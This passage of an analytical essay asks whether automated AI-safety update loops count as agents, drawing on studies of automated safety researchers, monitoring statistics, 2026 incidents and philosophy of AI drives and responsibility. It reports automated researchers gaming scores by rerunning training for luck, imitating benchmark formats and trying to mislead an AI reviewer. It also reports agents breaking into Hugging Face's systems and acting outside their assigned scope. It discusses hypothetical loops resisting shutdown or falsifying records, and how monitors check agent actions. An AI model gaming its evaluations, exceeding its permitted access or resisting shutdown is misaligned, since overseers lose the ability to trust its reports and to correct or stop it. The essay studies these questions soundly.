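closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43 percent, compared with 63 percent under an ordinary average. The automated researchers never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark for each failure was hidden from them entirely. The leading method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

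Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced human researchers to spend up to eight hours proposing methods, which yielded 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent, but Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

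Human guidance made no clear difference either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the automated researchers chose their own direction. When working on jailbreaks and on models hiding their uncertainty, the automated researchers switched to a different kind of training once it performed better.

Under the test that compares agents with devices, the hypothetical pipeline without people was probably a device. But an automated researcher that switched methods would behave as the agent hypothesis predicts, so a pipeline that included such researchers could probably count as an agent even without any staff. *A3*, by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), had already described an agent that repairs safety failures with minimal human intervention.

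The automated researchers don't seem to carry plans from one attempt to the next. Each attempt starts a fresh session, but the researcher keeps a file of what it has tried and how well it scored. The researchers also read one another's results on a forum, which does the same job as the invented company's attack library. Chen and colleagues tested how much shared information helps by removing some of it. Without the forum, a run on sycophancy closed 17.1 percent of the gap instead of 23.3 percent. Removing the literature survey reduced the figure from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. These were single runs, so the differences may partly be chance.

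The study's benchmarks also stayed the same while the automated researchers worked on them, and no opponents adapted to the repairs. The results therefore show that software can choose a repair, but not that it can keep choosing well against people who respond to each one.

### Where the people remained

People set the goals of this study. They chose the ten failures and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for future work, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, automated researchers find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

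People can also set a standard without quite intending to. For example, the release gate for this study rejected a method if the trained model did clearly worse on tests of general ability, meaning that the 95 percent confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. One test, of how well a model follows instructions, used only 200 prompts, so a method failed it only if the score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed. With four times as many prompts, the intervals would have been about half as wide, and those five methods would probably have failed. Anthropic's summary still describes the repairs as working "without degrading capabilities".

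Some automated researchers pursued the score in ways that the people had forbidden. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the researcher trained the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. One of the repeated runs reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues reported none as a success. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that a different model would have detected.

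Here, a component's goal differs from the aim of the people who run it. Repeating a run in the hope of a lucky result can raise an automated researcher's score, but it doesn't make the model safer. The repetition is therefore evidence that the automated researchers' behaviour is goal-directed, and a reason not to assume that their goal is the same as the loop's.

Chen and colleagues came closest to a commercial product when they asked Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to repair an early version of Opus 4.8. They allowed it to create training data but not to invent training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5 nearly matched the company's training on this measure but did not replace it in the released model.

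### Who does which job

The table compares the four loops. "Inferred" marks a role that the researchers don't state but that follows from how they set up their study.

| Job | OpenAI: Atlas | Shi and colleagues: Gemini | Liu and colleagues: self-play | Chen and colleagues: automated repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the threats | The company picks prompt injection; software and real attackers supply new forms of it | Researchers | Researchers (inferred) | Researchers |
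| Writes the attacks | Mainly a trained model; also human red teamers and real attackers | Mainly software, after early manual work | The model under training | Existing benchmarks and an AI auditor |
| Labels the failures | Not disclosed | A program that checks which tool the model called | A reward model | Fixed rules and AI judges |
| Sets the release gate | Not disclosed | The normal selection process; its criteria are not disclosed | No product release | Researchers, for the study only |
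| Approves release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No product release | An AI reviewer approves code for training; no product release |
| Can stop the loop | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Researchers (inferred) | A time limit or a plateau; also researchers (inferred) |

Software already writes most of the attacks in these loops and labels many of the failures. The invented company also hands these jobs to software early when it removes its people. The two companies that run products disclose almost nothing about the later jobs, approving a release and stopping the loop. Most definitions of agency in the previous sections depend on who does those later jobs or who chooses the aim, so the gaps in the public record make it hard to tell whether these loops meet those definitions.

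The gaps don't show whether people are still in the loop. A company has good security reasons not to publish its thresholds, and engineers may not think it worth mentioning that a manager signs every release. When OpenAI writes that it has sent a new version to all users, either a committee or a script could have made the decision.

### How much of the work AI now leads

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI does most of the task after a person gives a general instruction, and the person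 supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

AL4 and AL5 differ partly in who sets the goal. An AL4 task begins with a person's instruction, whereas an AL5 system would find the problem itself, decide what to do about it and deploy the solution. The rise to 26 percent therefore shows that AI is carrying out more of the work. People could still be setting every goal, although a general enough instruction leaves the AI many smaller goals to choose. The figure covers AI research and development as a whole, so the share in any one update loop could be much higher or lower.

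Anthropic's employees supervise the tasks they assign to agents, but software does nearly all of the additional safety checking on the internal platform they use most. About 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed more than one billion of the monitor's decisions for that month and found that it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

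As Claude writes more code, human review of it has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company explains this with Amdahl's law, which is also the basis for Gwern's prediction that competition would push people out of such loops. Anthropic's experience supports his account of the pressure to remove people, but it doesn't yet show that a company will respond by dropping human review.

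Anthropic measured all this itself, using internal records such as Slack messages, and it sells the model it was measuring. Its earlier evidence was even weaker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's judgement about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic now plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices and monitor important measurements.

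In November 2026, METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He acknowledged that Anthropic's extensive redactions make METR's work harder to check. The review is still better evidence than the company's index, because METR was free to reach its own conclusions. If METR is right, Claude leads a growing share of the work but does not yet lead the most important part.

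### Agents out of scope, and the power to stop

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models also acted outside their assigned scope. These agents pursued goals that nobody had assigned to the loops around them.

The incidents are strong evidence of agency in components, but they don't support the claim that a whole loop is one agent. If anything, they count slightly against it, since a component that acts independently of the rest makes the loop less unified. They also show how a gate can fail. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including an exercise that a model can't solve without going outside the permitted scope. The company changed what its gate measures in response to real-world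 incidents, whereas the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study could change their methods but not their benchmarks.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training of its models after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations, according to its August 31 post. In both cases the work stopped when the company decided to stop it, which is better evidence of who had that power than any description of a company's procedures. It doesn't show who inside the company made the decision, or whether the same people could stop a defensive loop such as the one around Atlas. Both companies acted only after the agents had gone out of scope. They could still stop the work then, but how useful that was depended on how soon they noticed the trouble.

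A company may be able to stop the loop and still have strong reasons to continue. Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory paused alone, it would mainly change which laboratory was in the lead. Attacks are another reason to continue when the loop defends a product. If OpenAI stopped retraining the Atlas agent but left it in use, attackers would keep planting instructions for it, and every trick that worked would keep working unless the safeguards around the model caught it.

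## What changes if the loop is called an agent

Two people could agree on every fact about an update loop, including who writes the attacks and who can stop the work, and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. The disagreement matters only if an agent would behave differently from a non-agent, or if the answer changes who is to blame for the loop's mistakes.

### Why a lasting goal might lead to self-protection

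The fear that agents resist shutdown goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a chess robot. A robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a powerful enough one would try to prevent that. It would also want more machines to help it play and would guard its goal, since a robot that came to prefer checkers would play less chess.

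In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the idea with more conditions. Some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent has a reason to survive if its final goal concerns the future and its being there would help achieve that goal. For software that can copy itself and swap memories, Bostrom thinks that preserving the goal may matter more than preserving any particular copy. He suggests that we might count such programs by the final values they serve, as "teleological threads".

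The filter loop resembles a thread of this kind, because the 2 percent target outlasts every filter. The loop discards a filter each week, but it could still tend to preserve itself, because that would mean preserving its pursuit of the target.

Whether the loop has a reason to resist shutdown depends on how its target is worded. A chess robot that aims to win games has one, because each further year of play adds wins. If the loop aimed to minimize the number of successful attacks on the assistant, closing the assistant would reduce that number to zero for good. A loop that pursued this goal intelligently would therefore have no reason to resist ending along with the product. It would have a reason to resist if the operator stopped the retraining but left the assistant in use. A target expressed as a rate is harder to interpret, because the rate is undefined when nobody attacks.

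Even a modest target can create an endless demand for resources. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips and, after making them, could keep using resources to check its work, as long as it lost nothing by checking. Suppose the red team succeeds in 1.9 percent of 5,000 attempts. Because chance affects the result, the operator can be only about 70 percent confident that the true rate is below 2 percent, assuming it had no earlier view of the rate. If the result stayed at 1.9 percent, 20,000 attempts would raise that confidence to about 85 percent, and 80,000 would raise it to about 98 percent. An operator who pays for machine time will stop at some point, but an agent that got it free would have no reason to. Drexler's penalty on resource use directly addresses this problem.

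Omohundro also thought that opponents make agents more rational, which is relevant to the objector's case. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources driving in circles, and rivals can profit from such inconsistencies until the person removes them. Attackers put similar pressure on an operator who trains only on the latest pages, because they can exploit the cutoff each time it swings back. But he added that competition corrects only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. A system would have to examine itself to remove the rest. Attackers exploit gaps in the filter and would like the loop to end, but they rarely get the chance to end it. Fighting them is therefore unlikely to teach the loop to protect itself.

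### The budget, the metric and the next round

Self-protection in the invented company could look ordinary. One rule gives the red team 20 percent more attempts after a failed week. Suppose the pipeline has two new filters, one with an attack success rate of 1.6 percent and one with 2.1 percent. If it submitted the worse filter, that filter would fail the gate, and the red team would get 6,000 attempts the following week instead of 5,000. A loop that did this to get the extra attempts would be giving up protection against attacks to gain resources.

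Protecting the metric could mean defending the old limit or tampering with the record, and each would be evidence of a different goal. If executives raised the limit to 3 percent so that the filter would block fewer harmless pages, a loop whose goal was to meet the old limit might go on rejecting filters that scored 2.5 percent. A loop whose goal was tied to the recorded number could accept the change and falsify the record. Omohundro described the same weakness in a chess robot whose goal is to raise its internal count of wins, since it can increase the count without playing.

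Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives some formal support for expecting agents to guard their goals. Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis and found that rational agents tend to favour preserving their desires, even if those desires are picked at random, and to favour choices that leave less to chance. This applies to systems that already choose rationally among such options, whereas the invented scripts read the settings file every Monday and use whatever limit they find there.

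Suppose the company restricted the assistant to pages from trusted partners, and this made the filter unnecessary. Closing the loop would then save money and leave users just as safe. A self-protecting loop might search for attacks on partner pages and fill its weekly report with the most alarming ones, or delay the software needed for the restriction. But the engineers might do the same to keep their jobs, in which case the resistance would be weak evidence that the 2 percent target had produced a drive to survive.

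### Tendencies without a will

Drexler replies in section 19.4 that long-term subgoals would only waste resources for a system with a bounded task. He grants in section 19.7 that the same tendencies appear in systems as a whole, as tropisms. Useful software tends not to be discarded. Security services protect it from tampering while allowing its owners to upgrade or replace it. AI systems typically gain resources by providing something of value, though some may do so through theft or fraud. He observes that participants in the global economy already pursue all these goals.

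If attacks stay rare and the finance department adds 7 percent to the filter's budget every year, the budget will roughly double in ten years. Each increase might seem reasonable to the person approving it, and the budget could double without anyone planning it.

In section 19.8, Drexler accuses some critics of a "motte and bailey argument", in which they defend the modest claim that capable systems tend to persist and gain resources, then proceed as if they had established the much stronger claim that these systems do so as a willful agent would. He rejects the stronger claim, though he allows that it can be useful to talk of an economy's "will". His charge is fair against anyone who infers from a growing budget that the loop wants more machines. It doesn't apply to Bostrom's original argument, which concerns agents that have final goals, and Drexler calls Bostrom's arguments carefully qualified.

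A tropism can still do harm. In a bank run, each depositor tries to save their own money, and together they can ruin the bank without any of them wanting to. Critch's stories of an economy that gradually excludes people also don't require a single agent. In the filter case, if the budget grew without anyone planning it, a thief would have more working attacks to steal.

Drexler agrees that such dangers exist. In section 14.8, where he also warns about coupled services, he says that people may well build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. Section 18.9 gives the example of a system driven by reinforcement learning, with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make that happen.

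Both sides therefore accept that a system could do serious harm, but tropisms and agents call for different precautions. If a budget grows because managers routinely approve increases, a firm cap will stop it. But Omohundro expected an intelligent agent to treat a barrier as a problem to solve. An agent forbidden to change its own code, for instance, might build another program to do the work.

### Observations that would tell them apart

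The most direct test is whether the loop spends resources to prevent its own shutdown when shutting it down would serve the operator. An engineer who opposes a shutdown because attackers are still getting through is doing her job, but she would not have that reason under the plan to read only partner pages.

The operator could test the software in a simulation of 40 weeks and, in 20 of them chosen at random, include the closure plan in the files the software reads. If the software used more machine time or wrote more alarming reports in those weeks, something in it would be responding to the prospect of closure. The files would have to make clear that closure was safe, because otherwise the extra work might be a sensible last check for users' benefit. The invented scripts would show no difference, because they don't read plans.

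Selection among many loops can produce something that looks like self-protection. Suppose 100 companies each run a loop, and half the loops produce alarming reports, which discourage managers from closing them. Every year, managers close 10 percent of the loops with alarming reports and 40 percent of the others. After three years, about 36 loops with alarming reports and 11 others remain, so more than three quarters of the survivors produce alarming reports. This can happen even if no loop has any information about closure. If a loop's reports are just as alarming when nobody has proposed closing it as when managers have, selection is probably the better explanation. Selection has a harder time explaining a loop whose reports change the first time managers propose closing it.

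The two budget examples suggest further tests. The operator could cap the red team's machine time and watch for attempts to get more another way, such as running attacks on computers reserved for a different project. If the pipeline kept submitting the worse of two filters, the operator could remove the rule that rewards failure. The pipeline would then stop if it had been seeking a larger budget, but continue if it had an ordinary fault.

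Finding no resistance would be weaker evidence than finding some, since a capable system might recognize the simulation or have no means of resisting. OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded in pausing work in 2026, but that doesn't show whether anything in the loop tried to prevent the pauses. A loop could meet several definitions of agency and still show no self-protection in any of these tests, so an operator worried about danger would learn more from the tests than from deciding whether to call the loop an agent.

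### Who answers for the loop's mistakes

Suppose a new version of the filter blocks every page of a small online shop for a week. The version passed the gate, which limits only the average rate of false alarms. No attacker caused the error, and no employee predicted it or chose the shop. The owner wants to know who is responsible for her lost sales.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. Traditionally, a manufacturer gives an operator control by specifying how a machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that changes its own rules during use doesn't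 fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a learning elevator that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the elevator will eventually minimize overall waiting times, yet have no way to predict that particular wait.

The shop owner's case is similar, because nobody predicted that the errors would fall on her website. However, the filter doesn't learn between releases, so the company could test the exact version it was about to release. The pipeline is the machine that learns during use. The company also knew, or should have known, that an average can hide a concentrated harm, even if it couldn't predict which shop would suffer. Matthias allows for this kind of responsibility when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers.

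Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks such gaps in responsibility are much rarer than many ethicists fear. If you choose to use equipment you know is dangerous and random, you can be responsible for the harm it does even if you couldn't predict it. Nyholm accepts that a self-driving car is a limited kind of agent. It pursues a destination, follows traffic rules, and defers to people who can stop or change it. But it can't defend its actions or understand criticism of them, so it isn't a responsible agent.

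He compares this with a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, so we hold the adult responsible. An agent can therefore do most of a job while someone else is responsible for it.

One of Nyholm's cases closely resembles an update loop. The makers of a car monitor how it drives and regularly update it so that it drives as they think it should. He thinks the people who make and update the car are mainly responsible for it. When one of Google's cars hit a bus in February 2016, the company accepted some responsibility and promised to update the software. After a fatal crash that May, Tesla said the customer was always in control and responsible, though it too promised to improve its equipment.

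By this reasoning, the people at the filter company are responsible for the shop's losses even if the pipeline is an agent. They chose the limits, they can see the results, and they can replace the filter. Nyholm's questions about responsibility include who supervises a machine, who can stop it and whose preferences it follows. An investigator can answer all of these without deciding whether the loop is an agent.

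Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can control and update, and accepts that gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost that control. If the company had given up its power to stop the loop, its staff could no longer supervise the loop in his sense. They would still have to answer for giving up that power, but they would be harder to blame for each later error.

Even with control in place, it may be unclear who is responsible. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, argues that worries about gaps remain justified when several people are involved but are not obviously collaborating. In the shop's case, an outside firm may have labelled similar pages as attacks, another company may have supplied the base model, and the manager who set the false alarm limit may have left two years ago.

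*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) offers a way to close some of these gaps by holding an organized collective responsible over and above its members. The company could then owe the shop owner compensation even if every employee had acted reasonably. This fits the earlier finding that the company is a much better candidate for group agency than the pipeline alone.

List (2021) extends the comparison to AI systems, which he thinks could themselves bear responsibility under certain conditions. They would have to be moral agents, since a system can pursue goals without being one. He therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers design them to function as moral agents, or if an arrangement transfers liability for what they do. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, considers the demand for moral AI too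 onerous. He adds that liability transfers can plausibly fill gaps in responsibility only by relying on independently justified norms of group responsibility, so AI doesn't require new ones.

Da Silva's point is persuasive in the shop owner's case. The pipeline can't pay her or explain why the errors affected her website, but the company can pay her and investigate the cause. Calling the pipeline an agent might hurt her if the company used the word to shift blame onto its software.

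European law already assigns responsibility for some of the work in such loops, whether or not the loop is an agent. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A provider is the person or organization that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Even if an automated red team carried out every attack in the required tests, the legal duty would still belong to the provider.

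The invented filter would almost certainly fall outside Article 55 because it does only one narrow job. The article also doesn't specify who should compensate a particular victim. The fact that it places duties on the provider doesn't prove that the provider is the only agent involved, because legislators have practical reasons to choose an organization that can keep records and pay fines.
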